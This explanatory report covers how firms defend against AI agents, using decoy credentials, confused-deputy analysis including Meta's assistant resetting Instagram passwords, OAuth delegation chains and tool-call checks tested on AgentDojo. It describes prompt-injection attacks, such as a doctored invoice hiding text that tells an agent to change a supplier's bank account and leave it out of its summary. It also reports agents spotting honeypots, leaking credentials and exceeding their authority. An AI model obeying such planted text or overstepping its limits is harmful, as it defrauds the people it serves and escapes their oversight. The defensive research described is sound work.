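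The instruction to explore probably explains much of the difference from Ghifiardi's first study. The agent in that study had a working key after a few requests and no reason to look further. Tracebit's agents had to search an unfamiliar account for a way to gain privileges, and they read stored secrets as they went. In the July test, no agent completed a route of attack without setting off the single decoy secret. However, this result rests on few cases, because only 15% of the runs with the decoy completed any route. That would be about 11 runs if half of the 152 runs had the decoy.

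In *Context bombs*, Tracebit's own summary of the July test, Cox (2026) calls eight minutes "an uncomfortably short window" to notice, understand and contain an attack. If Tracebit counts the eight minutes from when the agent touches the canary, a delay in the logs could use up most of that time.

Defenders had even less time in the firm's next test. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026) gave seven models two hours each to reach any of nine objectives, such as reading protected data or gaining privileges. The baseline environment contained ordinary canaries, but agents still reached an objective in 70 of 71 baseline runs, and did so within five minutes in 41 of them. This fits Ghifiardi's finding that a canary reports an attack without preventing it. A person could rarely respond within five minutes, so the cut-off has to be automatic to protect the first target.

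Tracebit also sells "context bombs", decoy content meant to slow attacks down by triggering the attacking model's safety guardrails or drawing the agent into wasted work. With nine such techniques combined, agents reached an objective in 13 of 70 runs. OpenAI's Astra achieved eight of those 13 successes in ten attempts, though its average run lasted 81 minutes instead of 9. Tracebit says that more capable models are harder to deceive. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* notes that the July test did not include models with their guardrails removed, which an attacker could use.

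### Evidence from outside Tracebit

Tracebit sells the canaries it tests and is open about its stake. When introducing the June test, it writes that offensive AI agents "represent an existential threat to a company like Tracebit". That is a good reason to look for independent results, but Datadog Security Labs' *Autonomous offensive security agents, impactful application flaws, and fwd:cloudsec videos* summarizes the June findings as news and does not report a second test.

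Horizon3.ai, another security company, compared 21 models with 47 human security testers in a larger study, *What the Largest Controlled Study of AI Attackers Reveals About Cyber Deception*. The models chose to attack a decoy 78.5% of the time and the humans 37%. The study used questionnaires, so it measures what a model says it would attack, which may differ from what an agent does during a real intrusion. An outside commentary, hrbrmstr's *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (2026), adds that ordinary lures such as a fake password file still work well on human intruders.

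Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, come closest to an independent check. They work at Soongsil University in South Korea and tested live attacks on vulnerable web applications. Their defence works in three steps:

1. Before any attack, two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the application's source code and plan decoys for it, such as fake pages, hints that lead to them, and fake credentials.
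2. A router passes each visitor to the real application until the visitor touches a decoy or sends an attack to a part of the application that the plan marks as risky.
3. From then on, the router sends that visitor's new requests to an isolated copy of the application, which holds a fake secret.

The attackers included ARTEX, the framework that criminals have used to search for leaked keys. Without the defence, ARTEX compromised 20 of 40 applications. With it, ARTEX compromised none, although only 31 of those runs were valid. On 20 applications that were not used to design the defence, ARTEX's successes fell from 15 to none. Claude Opus 4.8's successes fell from 26 of 40 to 5 on the applications the researchers had used to develop the defence. With so few runs, ARTEX's true success rate against the defence could still be about 12% on applications it can otherwise break into.

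ARTEX's reports suggest that it also accepted much of what it found as genuine. In 30 of 120 tasks, it reported a planted secret as real, despite instructions to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts. Roh and colleagues recorded at most one such secret per run, so the reports may contain more fakes.

The two defences faced different problems, so these results need not contradict Ghifiardi's finding that a canary adds no prevention. Roh and colleagues left the real weakness open, so an alarm could still prevent harm, and the router acted on the alarm at once. ARTEX's attack worked in about half of the defended runs, but on the copy. The decoys don't account for all of the protection, since the router also reacted to requests that looked like attacks. Routing was also easier than it would be in a real company, because each attacker came in through its own entrance. A real attacker who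 changed address would look like a new visitor.

Whether decoys work depends on more than their placement. Roh and colleagues describe two other systems that leave the real weakness reachable. AgentTrap, which puts decoys beside the vulnerable page, reduced the rate of successful attacks only from 95.8% to 79.2%. AgentSnare, which uses a trail of clues to lure the agent towards a decoy machine, had no real break-ins on 15 tasks. The two systems were tested differently, so the lures alone may not explain the difference in results.

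### Agents that recognise decoys

A decoy is of little use against an agent that can recognize it. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of an attacking agent called Rouxii on widely used open-source honeypots. The agent identified them correctly in 97% of cases when it was told what to look for, and in 19% when it wasn't.

That gap suggests that the knowledge mattered more than the agent's general ability. The gap also depends on the decoys being well known. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, finds that many owners leave open-source honeypots in their default configuration. Anyone who learns to recognise one copy can recognise thousands. TruffleHog's list of accounts behind free AWS canaries worked on the same principle. Chauhan and Revankar point out that adding more canaries doesn't help against an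 attacker who can pick out the real key.

Agents do not always act on their suspicions. Horizon3.ai reports that models whose reasoning identified a trap still attacked it about 73% of the time. In five runs, ARTEX labelled one item a decoy but reported another planted secret as genuine. This helps defenders for now, but they should not count on it. An attacker can instruct an agent to avoid anything suspicious, and Pasquini and colleagues mention agents that already skip machines they suspect.

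Such caution makes attacks less likely to succeed. When Tracebit told agents in its June test that deception might be present, the share of runs ending in full compromise fell from 20% to 3%, Smith reports. The agents still set off canaries, according to Datadog Security Labs. The vague warning seems to have made them hesitate over real targets without helping them identify the fake ones. Cox notes that defenders can't use this directly, because attackers write their agents' prompts.

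The best way for defenders to keep agents from recognizing decoys is to make each one unique, so that an attacker can't reuse what worked on the last victim. This used to take a lot of manual work, but Roh and colleagues needed only about $2 and 7 to 16 minutes of planning for a typical application. Weinberg's PHANTOM generator also aims to make each decoy unique. Even a unique decoy may not fool a strong model.

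Decoys also need replacing. Tracebit warns that AI can sift enough data to spot old canaries that no longer match their surroundings. The firm uses language models to suggest canaries that suit an account and to vary them over time. It also recommends giving the finished environment to a model with no memory of the planning and asking for its opinion, both with and without a warning that some resources may be decoys.

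*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, USENIX Security Symposium 2025) describes decoys designed specifically for language models. They exploit models' biases and limited memory to expose attacking agents or trap them in loops. Such decoys may stop working as models improve, whereas an ordinary fake credential relies only on the attacker wanting a credential.

A decoy's location matters as much as its appearance. Ghifiardi's second study suggests leaving a canary wherever the company has just closed a leak. Suppose the company with the invoice agent moves the administrator's key out of the shared folder, gives the finance scripts another way to fetch it, and leaves a canary in the old place. The next time a payment fails and the agent looks for a stronger key, it finds the canary. When the agent tries it, the payment fails again and the company gets an alarm.

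A decoy works best where an attacker has to pass, but legitimate agents may pass there too. The old key's place in the folder is a good spot because no legitimate task needs anything from it any more. A canary would be poorly placed among the credentials that the invoice agent loads for every payment.

### What an alarm proves, and what silence proves

An alarm on use doesn't establish who used the canary or why, and what the company can infer depends on the kind of misuse.

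A request that uses the canary from an unknown outside address is strong evidence of key theft. The place that held the canary has almost certainly leaked, but the thief may not have used any of the real keys from there yet.

If the request comes from the agent's own machine, the cause is less clear. A hidden instruction may have sent the agent looking for credentials, or the agent may have overreached on its own. Irregular, an AI security company, warns that an agent can take offensive action against its owner without anyone directing it to. The canary's log entry would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the company running the agent needs to know what the agent had read and what its principal had asked for.

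An alarm that fires when a canary appears somewhere, such as in an outgoing email, proves that the agent was about to disclose a credential, but not that an attacker asked for one. In Okta's test, for example, the agent gave its credentials away unprompted.

When a task is split across agents, an alarm from one gives the company little information about the others. If the agent that exports the supplier list uses a canary, the company has a reason to investigate that agent, but the alarm doesn't link it to the agent that later changes a supplier's bank details.

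How much silence proves depends on how likely the misuse was to touch a canary. Suppose the company puts the chance of an intruder in one of its systems this month at 1 in 100, and the month passes without an alarm. If *b* is the initial chance and *r* the chance that the intruder would have set off a canary, and false alarms are negligible, then

chance of an intruder after silence = *b* × (1 − *r*) / (1 − *b* × *r*)

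| Chance that the intruder would set off a canary | Chance of an intruder after a silent month |
|---|---|
| 95% | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 50% | About 1 in 200 |
| 0% | 1 in 100 |

An agent that searches a whole cloud account might belong in the first row, if Tracebit's figures hold elsewhere. A thief who already has the invoice agent's payment key and wants nothing else belongs in the last row. The doctored invoice that causes the agent to pay the wrong account also belongs there, because the agent makes that payment with the key it is supposed to use.

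## What makes an agent a confused deputy, and which records show it?

The invoice agent is a confused deputy when a doctored invoice causes it to use its own key to pay an attacker. The name comes from a 1970s compiler fault that shows why ordinary permission checks allow such actions.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy describes an incident at Tymshare, which sold time on its computers. He calls it a "nearly true story" with inessential details changed.

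Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Customers could run the compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file called STAT in SYSX. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

The same directory held Tymshare's billing records, in a file called BILL. Customers had no right to write to BILL, but one learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in SYSX, so the operating system let it open BILL for writing, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

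Both permission checks were correct. The customer had permission to run the compiler, and the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. Nothing checked whether the customer could write to BILL, because the request to open the file came from the compiler.

Hardy considers and rejects several repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write debugging output to SYSX, but some people had a right to put files there. It could refuse BILL as a file name, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one was added.

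He also notes that the code for debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler the licence. An AI agent can become dangerous in the same way. While an agent only summarises invoices, a doctored invoice can at worst produce a misleading summary. If the company later gives that agent a payment key, the same invoice can cost the company money, even though the agent still reads invoices the same way.

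### Ambient authority and capabilities

Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler needed Tymshare's authority to write the statistics and the customer's to write the debugging output, but could not indicate which one it was using. Ambient authority means rights that a program always holds and can use for any request, such as the compiler's licence or the invoice agent's payment key.

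Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities. The compiler could then open the debugging file with the customer's authority, so an attempt to open BILL would fail. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and the system had permissions for things other than files. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, and when Hardy last wrote them down, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

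He came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and carry the right to use it. Under this design, Tymshare gives the compiler a capability for STAT, and the customer gives it one for the debugging file. The customer has no capability for BILL, so can't supply one. GNU's glossary entry *confused deputy* says the problem can arise when naming a thing is separate from having permission to use it.

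For the invoice agent, the payment system could create a capability each time the purchasing department approves an order. Each capability would allow one payment, for example up to €9,400 to the account on file for supplier 4417. The agent would hold no general payment key. A doctored invoice could still give a new account number, but the agent could not pay money into that account.

This would not prevent every wrong payment. An agent with forty invoices to pay might hold forty capabilities, and hidden text in one invoice could cause it to pay the wrong supplier on the list. Hardy's compiler doesn't have this problem, because fixed code determines which capability goes with which output, whereas a language model chooses each time. But the money would at least go to a supplier the company knows.

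Hardy had a stake in capabilities because he worked for Key Logic, which built an operating system based on them. He reports that the company's systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists. He also warns that adding capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes did more harm than good, because the resulting systems combined the disadvantages of both. A company with 200 agents would probably face that problem, because many of the services its agents call check a key against a list of permissions.

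### Which misuse makes an agent a confused deputy?

Hardy's case suggests three conditions for a confused deputy:

1. The agent can use some authority that another party lacks.
2. That party influences what the agent does with it.
3. The agent acts for that party, and nothing checks whether the party had a right to the action.

The doctored invoice meets all three conditions. The attacker can't order payments from the company, but the invoice text supplies the account number, and the payment service checks only the agent's key.

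Key theft doesn't make the agent a confused deputy if the thief uses the key from another machine, because the thief then holds the authority directly and the agent takes no part. The agent's own records will look normal, so the company has to look for the theft in the payment service's records.

Overreach may or may not make an agent a confused deputy, depending on the authority of the person it acts for. The invoice agent used an administrator's key to make a €14,000 payment for the head of accounts, although its limit was €10,000. If she has no right to approve €14,000 herself, the agent used authority she lacked to do what she wanted, much as the compiler did for the customer. She meant no harm, but Hardy's conditions don't depend on motive. If she could have approved the payment, only the agent lacked authority, and it looks more like an employee who borrowed a key than a confused deputy.

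When a task is split across agents, some of them can be confused deputies while others are not. An agent that changes a supplier's bank details after an email from a stranger is a confused deputy, because the stranger has no right to change them. But an agent that looks up which managers are on leave may be answering a colleague who is entitled to ask.

### The Instagram takeovers

In May 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant for help. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the method, based on a video that hackers posted on Telegram. The attacker connected through an internet address near the victim's home town, requested a password reset, and asked the assistant in a chat to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the attacker used the code to reset the password. The hijacked accounts included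 those of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, confirms that outsiders used the tool to reset passwords. But Meta maintains that the tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the email address matched the one on the account.

Meta notified at least 20,225 people, according to This Week in Security, which cites the company's filing in Maine. SecurityWeek notes that the owners may have accessed some of the accounts themselves, so fewer accounts may have been hijacked.

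The recovery system was a confused deputy whichever account of the fault is correct. It used its right to reset the passwords at the request of attackers who had no such right, without checking whether they did. Meta's explanation changes which component should have made the check. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* cites a security blog that describes the case as a textbook confused deputy. The article also calls it a prompt injection, but the attackers asked the assistant directly and did not need to hide instructions in anything it read.

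According to Meta's letter and the hackers' claims relayed by Krebs on Security, the attackers could not get into accounts with two-factor authentication switched on. This contradicts The Decoder's report that the attack bypassed it entirely.

The most useful evidence in Meta's case was the email address. A request to send a reset link to an address that had never belonged to the account should have stood out, and Meta promised to fix its address check before relaunching the tool. Better records of who was asking would not have helped much, because people who use account recovery are locked out and can't be expected to log in first.

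### Six fields that a log needs

A log needs several pieces of information to show that an agent has acted for the wrong party:

- **The agent's own identity** separates the invoice agent from the other 199 agents, and from a thief who has copied its key.
- **The principal** separates work for the head of accounts from work for the purchasing manager.
- **The delegation chain** shows which other agents handled the request first.
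- **The task identifier** links the action to one request, even if the work runs through several sessions.
- **The resource** is the exact thing the agent acted on, such as a bank account and not only a supplier's name.
- **The origin of the instruction** is where the agent got the details of the action, such as a message from its principal or an attachment from a stranger.

The table shows the fraudulent payment in an ordinary log and in one with these fields.

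| Field | Ordinary log | Fuller log |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02 | 14:02 |
| Action | Create payment, €9,400, succeeded | Create payment, €9,400, succeeded |
| Agent | Invoice agent (from its key) | Invoice agent (from its own certificate) |
| Principal | Missing | Head of accounts |
| Delegation chain | Missing | Head of accounts → invoice agent |
| Task | Missing | Pay invoices, week 41 |
| Resource | Supplier 4417 | Supplier 4417, account ending 0093, not on file |
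| Origin of instruction | Missing | Account number came from an emailed attachment |

Recording the principal and the task resolves the ambiguity that Mishra and Sharad found in ordinary logs, where one payment could belong to either of two managers' requests. But these fields don't reveal this fraud, because a legitimate payment in the same batch would have the same agent, principal, chain and task. Only the resource and the origin are grounds for suspicion, and the investigator has to interpret the origin carefully because legitimate account numbers also arrive in attachments.

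The origin is also the hardest field to fill in. The software that runs the agent can search the documents the agent has read and record which one contained the account number, but it can't reliably determine which text caused the language model to make the payment. If the number appears in two documents, or the model assembled it from several pieces, the log may give the wrong origin or none.

The software around the model should record the fields and store them where the agent can't edit them. The hidden text in the doctored invoice includes an instruction to leave the change of account out of the agent's summary, and an agent that writes its own audit record might leave the change out of that too.

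### Putting the principal and the agent in one token

Some of these fields can be included in the request itself. OAuth is a family of standards that let a program use a service on someone's behalf by presenting a token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a way to exchange one token for another. It is a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical rules.

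For the invoice agent, the exchange could work like this:

1. The head of accounts logs in, and the company's token service issues a token that identifies her.
2. The agent sends the service her token, called the subject token, and a second token that identifies the agent, called the actor token. It asks for a new token to use with the payment service.
3. The token service checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for her. Her own token can include a "may_act" entry that names the agent as someone who may.
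4. The token service issues a new token that names both of them.

The contents of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-token-service",
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "sub": "head-of-accounts",
  "scope": "create-payment",
  "exp": 1791208980,
  "act": {
    "sub": "invoice-agent"
  }
}
```

Each entry is called a claim. The subject claim, "sub", identifies the principal, and the actor claim, "act", identifies the agent that is using her authority. The other claims give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, what the token allows, and when it expires. The expiry time is written as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. Here it is 14:03 UTC on 5 October 2026, a minute after the payment.

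The actor token is optional, but without it the agent can only obtain a token that identifies the head of accounts, not one that also names the agent. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, and call it delegation when the token names both. Under impersonation, the payment service would record that the head of accounts made the payment, and an investigator would need other records to discover that an agent was involved.

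Jones and colleagues warn that if the token service doesn't authenticate the program making the request, anyone with a stolen token can trade it for others. Cancelling the stolen token may not stop the thief, because the standard doesn't require the new tokens to be cancelled too. Short lifetimes limit the damage, and one example in the standard uses a token that lasts 60 seconds.

### What nested actor claims are for

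Suppose the invoice agent now hands approved payments to a separate payment agent. When the payment agent exchanges the token it received for a new one, the token service can nest one actor claim inside another:

```json
{
  "sub": "head-of-accounts",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "invoice-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and the most deeply nested is the earliest. The example omits the other claims, which work as before. This nesting records the link that was missing when one agent called a service for another and the log showed only the second agent.

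Jones and colleagues' standard requires the payment service to consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor when it decides whether to allow a payment. The earlier actors nested in the token are for information only. The service may therefore refuse every payment from the payment agent, but the standard doesn't allow it to refuse only those that came through the invoice agent.

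That rule covers only access decisions, so the company can still log the nested names and use them to investigate. It could also raise an alarm when an unusual agent appears in a chain, as long as it doesn't use the alarm to decide whether the payment goes through.

The standard, RFC 8693, also does not specify how token services should build, preserve or check a chain over several exchanges, as Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a draft that has not become a standard. Two companies may therefore handle the same chain differently, and an agent's name may disappear when work passes from one to the other.

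Their draft would add an identifier that stays the same from the first agent to the last, which could serve as the task identifier in the log. The draft would also let a service consider the earlier actors when deciding whether to grant access, provided the token discloses them. It offers two levels of evidence. At the lower level, everyone relies on the token service's account of the chain. At the higher level, each agent also signs a proof of its own step, and every new token carries a code that links the latest proof to the earlier ones. An investigator can later check that each agent took part, but only if the company has kept the proofs.

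Showing more of the chain of agents helps investigators but can expose information to other companies. For instance, a supplier's payment service might receive the names of internal agents. Prasad and colleagues therefore let the token show the full chain, part of it, or only the current actor. One of their examples of the most private setting is a bank's wire-payment system, where the service that makes the payment doesn't receive the names of the earlier agents, so an investigator has to get them from the token service's records.

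### How an agent proves its own identity

An actor claim is only as reliable as the actor token behind it. If all 200 agents share one key, the token service can't identify which agent sent a request. Workload identity addresses this by giving each running program its own identity. The system that starts the invoice agent confirms which program it is and where it runs, then issues a short-lived credential tied to a private key. The agent proves its identity by signing with that key, so a thief who copies only the credential can't use it.

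SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identity, already covers programs in general. The IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) group is working on standards for programs that call each other across systems. According to notes from an IETF meeting in July 2026, the group had received a lot of feedback on its workload credential format and hoped to finish before the next meeting, in San Francisco.

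Workload identity makes key theft easier to detect and harder to carry out. It does not help detect or prevent the doctored invoice attack, because the genuine invoice agent itself reads the hidden text and makes the payment.

NIST, the US standards institute, said in an August 2026 post that people sharing too many of their own credentials with agents is an emerging problem, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. An agent that logs in as its user leaves the same record as one using an impersonation token, and usually has all of the user's rights.

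### Standards for agent delegation in 2026

Most of the building blocks existed before AI agents became common, and much of the current work combines them. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies WIMSE and OAuth to agents and proposes no new protocols. Its six contributors come from companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. By September 2026, the WIMSE group had adopted the draft and replaced it with one of its own, which gives the work more standing than proposals from individuals.

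Several of those proposals address delegation. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) proposes giving the actor claim the same structure in three kinds of token, so that a service can read it the same way in each. His working draft also distinguishes the registered software, the person who authorised the action and the party carrying it out, a distinction services may otherwise have to infer. Another draft, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026), combines delegation through several agents with evidence that the user consented. Internet drafts expire after six months unless someone renews or replaces them, so a company that builds on one of these may have to change its software later.

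The San Francisco meeting also included an exploratory session on delegation and traceability for agents. Flanagan reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that much of the discussion there was about old problems that standards groups had never fully solved, such as delegation and accountability. Her earlier article, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (2026), lists the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, among the other organisations working on AI standards.

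NIST's February 2026 request for comments drew more than 600 responses. Fisher (2026) argued in the August post *Back to the Future* that agents need the same identity foundation as people and ordinary programs. In October, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for each agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and a record of its actions that it can't alter.

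Under the principles, stopping a confused deputy requires combining delegation, minimal permissions, a separation between what the agent may do and what it decides to try, and access decisions that follow fixed rules. NIST acknowledges that standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle, and it plans demonstrations and a detailed practice guide. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads its identity programme, said that standards are normally much more mature by the time NIST starts this kind of work.

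### What a complete chain leaves out

Even if every agent supported these standards, the fraudulent payment would carry a valid token, with the head of accounts as the subject and the invoice agent as the actor, as in any legitimate payment. Signed proofs wouldn't help, because the agent would sign its step with its own key while following the attacker's instructions. Prasad and colleagues state that a valid chain does not imply that the content of a request is safe or correct.

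Their draft does require one check that reduces the risk of a confused deputy. Before exchanging a token, the token service must confirm that the agent presenting it was one of the token's intended recipients. If the calendar agent obtains a token meant for the invoice agent and tries to exchange it, the service should refuse. But the check still passes when a doctored invoice has misled the invoice agent, because that agent is the intended recipient of its own token.

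The chain may also leave out whether the first person in it had the authority to delegate. The head of accounts acts for the company, which may have limited what she can approve. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports on a November 2026 presentation by Marie Eichholtzer, a World Bank specialist, on agents that use government services. She recommended that every grant of authority record the principal, whoever granted the authority on the principal's behalf, the permitted acts, their limits, and whether the agent may pass the authority on. With that information, an investigator could determine whether the €14,000 payment exceeded the head of accounts' authority or only the agent's.

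Eichholtzer also rated how well existing infrastructure supports the checks a service needs to make. The ratings were strong for authenticating the person who approves an action, partial for establishing whom an agent acts for, and "to be built" for confirming that a specific action falls within the agent's authority.

For some payments, a company can build that check from facts it has before the agent starts. The invoice agent's token allows it to create payments but doesn't limit who receives them. If the token also named the supplier's account on file and the amount on the purchase order, it would work much like one of Hardy's capabilities, and the payment service could refuse payments to any other account. But if a purchasing manager asks the agent to settle a disputed bill, nobody may know the right amount until the agent has read the correspondence, some of which comes from the other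 side of the dispute.

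## How can an action be checked against the task it is meant to serve?

A simple mismatch check refuses payments to any account except the one on file, but an attacker can get around it by changing the account on file. Suppose the company has also let the invoice agent correct supplier records, and the head of accounts asks it to "pay the March invoices". An attacker has hidden text in one invoice instructing the agent to replace supplier 4417's bank account and then pay as usual. If the agent obeys, the payment goes to the account on file and passes the check, so the company has to catch the change to the supplier's record.

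The software that runs the agent can inspect each tool call the model proposes before the tool carries it out. If the call would change an account number, for example, the software can compare it with the agent's usual work, a record of the request, a second model's opinion, or what the agent would do without the request. It can also check where the new number came from.

### How often agents act for the wrong principal

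In *Agent-Fence*, Puppala, Hossain and colleagues (2026) attacked eight common agent designs in 14 ways. All eight ran on Qwen2.5-32B and worked through 91 research questions while the attacks built up over several turns. The researchers recorded a security break when the log showed that an agent had exceeded its authority or that an attack had corrupted its goals or answers. The average break rate ranged from 29% to 51% across the designs.

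In 27% of the breaks, the agent had obeyed a source with no authority over it or acted under the wrong identity. The average break rate was about 40%, so this happened in roughly one attacked run in nine.

Attacks meant to confuse an agent about who had authority caused breaks in 54% of runs. Puppala and colleagues rated seven of the eight designs as only partly exposed to such attacks, which is hard to reconcile with this result because that label usually means a break rate below 30%. Every run was under attack, so the study also can't show how often agents serve the wrong principal in ordinary work.

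Agents also exceed their authority when nobody is attacking them. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) collects 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond what a well-meaning principal had asked. A collection of cases can't show how often this happens, but it adds to the limited evidence on overreach.

Some failures begin when an agent's limits change while it is working. *CoSec* (2026) sorts 795 such failures by cause. In 30%, the agent carried on with a job or transaction it had begun under the old limits, and in 19% it kept using a withdrawn permission. A mismatch check therefore needs the agent's current limits, which may differ from those it had when the task began.

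### AgentDojo, the common test

Researchers have tested many of these checks on the benchmark introduced in *AgentDojo* (2024). It has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack applications, and 629 attack cases. Each attack case pairs a user's task with an attacker's task and hides the attacker's instructions in data the agent reads. A program then determines which of the two tasks the agent completed.

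The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's task. Utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes, and the drop in utility when there is no attack shows how much useful work is lost to a defence. Both measures are needed because a defence that blocked every tool call would stop every attack, but the agent could not complete any user task that needs tools. Results also depend on the model and the wording of the attack, so each defence is best compared with the undefended agent in the same study.

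### Fixed rules and baselines of normal work

A fixed rule needs only the agent's role and the proposed call. For example, the company might let the invoice agent correct a supplier's address but never its bank account. The software would then refuse any change to the bank account, whatever the invoice contained. Checking such a rule takes almost no compute because it doesn't use a language model.

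A baseline compares an action with past behaviour instead of a written rule. If the company's invoice agents have corrected 3,000 addresses and never changed a bank account, an attempt to change one stands out. The company chooses how rare a call must be to raise an alarm. Baselines suit narrow roles best, because agents vary their steps even when they repeat a task. A €9,400 payment to the wrong supplier would not stand out, because the agent makes payments of that size every day.

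*LivePI* (2026) tests fixed rules on an agent with access to cryptocurrency wallets, firewall settings, private information and email. When the researchers added seven custom rules to a standard set, none of the suite's attacks succeeded. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.3-Codex, lost little usefulness on 123 ordinary tasks from a separate benchmark. But the researchers wrote the custom rules for the environment they were attacking. The result shows that a few simple rules can protect against dangers the defender has foreseen, though a company may not foresee the ones it will face.

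### Binding the request to the action

The bank-account rule would also stop the agent when the head of accounts wants a supplier's details changed. A more flexible check records what she asked for and compares each call with the record. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) separates the request as she typed it, the software's interpretation of it, and a limited record that the server enforces. For "pay the March invoices", the record might allow the agent to read the invoices and create payments but not to alter suppliers. The interpretation is the weak step, because if the software decides that paying invoices includes keeping supplier records up to date, the server will enforce that mistake.

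*Mandato* (2026) has the principal sign the limits. Each entry in its mandate covers one tool and gives limits on the arguments, an optional quota, and one of three treatments. The software carries out a matching call automatically, asks a person to confirm it, or forbids it. A mandate for the March invoices could look like this:

| Tool | Limits on arguments | Quota | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
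| Create payment | One of 40 listed accounts, up to €10,000 | €150,000 in total | Automatic |
| Create payment | Any other account, up to €10,000 | One a day | Confirm |
| Update supplier | Address or telephone number | 20 in total | Automatic |
| Update supplier | Bank account | None | Forbid |

The mandate lists the 40 accounts themselves, so a later change to the database does not alter where the money may go. The language for writing limits is deliberately simple, with little beyond exact values, lists and numeric ranges, so the software can explain each decision in one line per limit.

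For a call that needs confirmation, the company can separate drafting from committing:

1. The agent drafts the change, and the server stores it without carrying it out.
2. The server computes a digest, a short code that changes if anyone alters the draft.
3. The head of accounts sees the supplier, the old account and the new one, and signs the digest.
4. The server computes the digest again and carries out the change only if it matches what she signed.

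*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a signature of this kind. The signed data include the specific action, the service that should receive it, and a counter that only goes up, so nobody can reuse an old approval. A separate marker distinguishes actions a person approved from those that merely fall within the agent's mandate.

The protection disappears if the system that moves the money doesn't check the record. *Signed but Unbound* (2026) describes this gap in AP2, a protocol for purchases by agents. AP2 records what the user asked for, the shopping cart they approved and the authorisation to pay. But when the payment settles in cryptocurrency, the currency's software enforces only the fields that the wallet signed. If the signature isn't linked to AP2's records, a payment the user never authorised can still go through. The invoice agent has the same problem if its bank accepts any order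 that carries the payment key.

Checking a signature takes little computing, so the main burden is the approver's time. A list of permitted tools is a much cruder record of the request. A defence called Tool Filter has the language model choose which tools the task needs before it starts, and removes the rest. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this defence on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, it cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 51% to 6.5%, but the share of tasks completed without an attack fell from 80% to 66%. With o3-mini, that share fell from 58% to 4%, because the model had removed almost every tool. A list of tools also can't stop an attack that uses only the tools the task needs, such as one that sends a payment to the wrong account.

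### A second model as judge

A second language model can read the request and the proposed action and judge whether they fit. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, December 2024) describes an early version. The judge extracts every instruction from the conversation and scores, from 0 to 1, how much each one contributes to each of the user's goals. If a tool call scores zero for every goal, the software blocks it and reminds the agent what the user wanted.

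With GPT-4o as both agent and judge, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 48% to 2%. The share of user tasks completed under attack rose from 50% to 70%, because the agent resumed the task after a reminder. Attacks succeeded most often on the banking tasks, at 6%. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since both the models and the attacks have changed.

The scoring rule could let the invoice agent change a supplier's account details without authorisation. If the judge accepts the invoice's claim that the old account has closed, updating the details does contribute to paying the invoice. The judge needs to check whether the head of accounts authorised the update, not just whether it helps pay the invoice.

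Meta's AlignmentCheck reads the agent's whole sequence of reasoning and actions and looks for drift from the user's goal. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, tested it on 600 scenarios of their own, half of them attacks. It caught more than 80% of the attacks and wrongly flagged less than 4% of the harmless scenarios. At rates of exactly 80% and 4%, a company with 10,000 sessions a day, 20 of them malicious, would get 16 true alarms and about 400 false ones.

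AlignmentCheck with Llama 4 Maverick cut attack success on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 2.9%. Utility fell from 47.7% to 43.1%, which means the check flagged about one in ten harmless tasks that agents had completed correctly. Chennabasappa and colleagues measured this by replaying recorded sessions from ten models, so no agent could recover after an alarm. They call the check experimental and report much longer delays than with a small text classifier, because a large model has to read the record as it grows.

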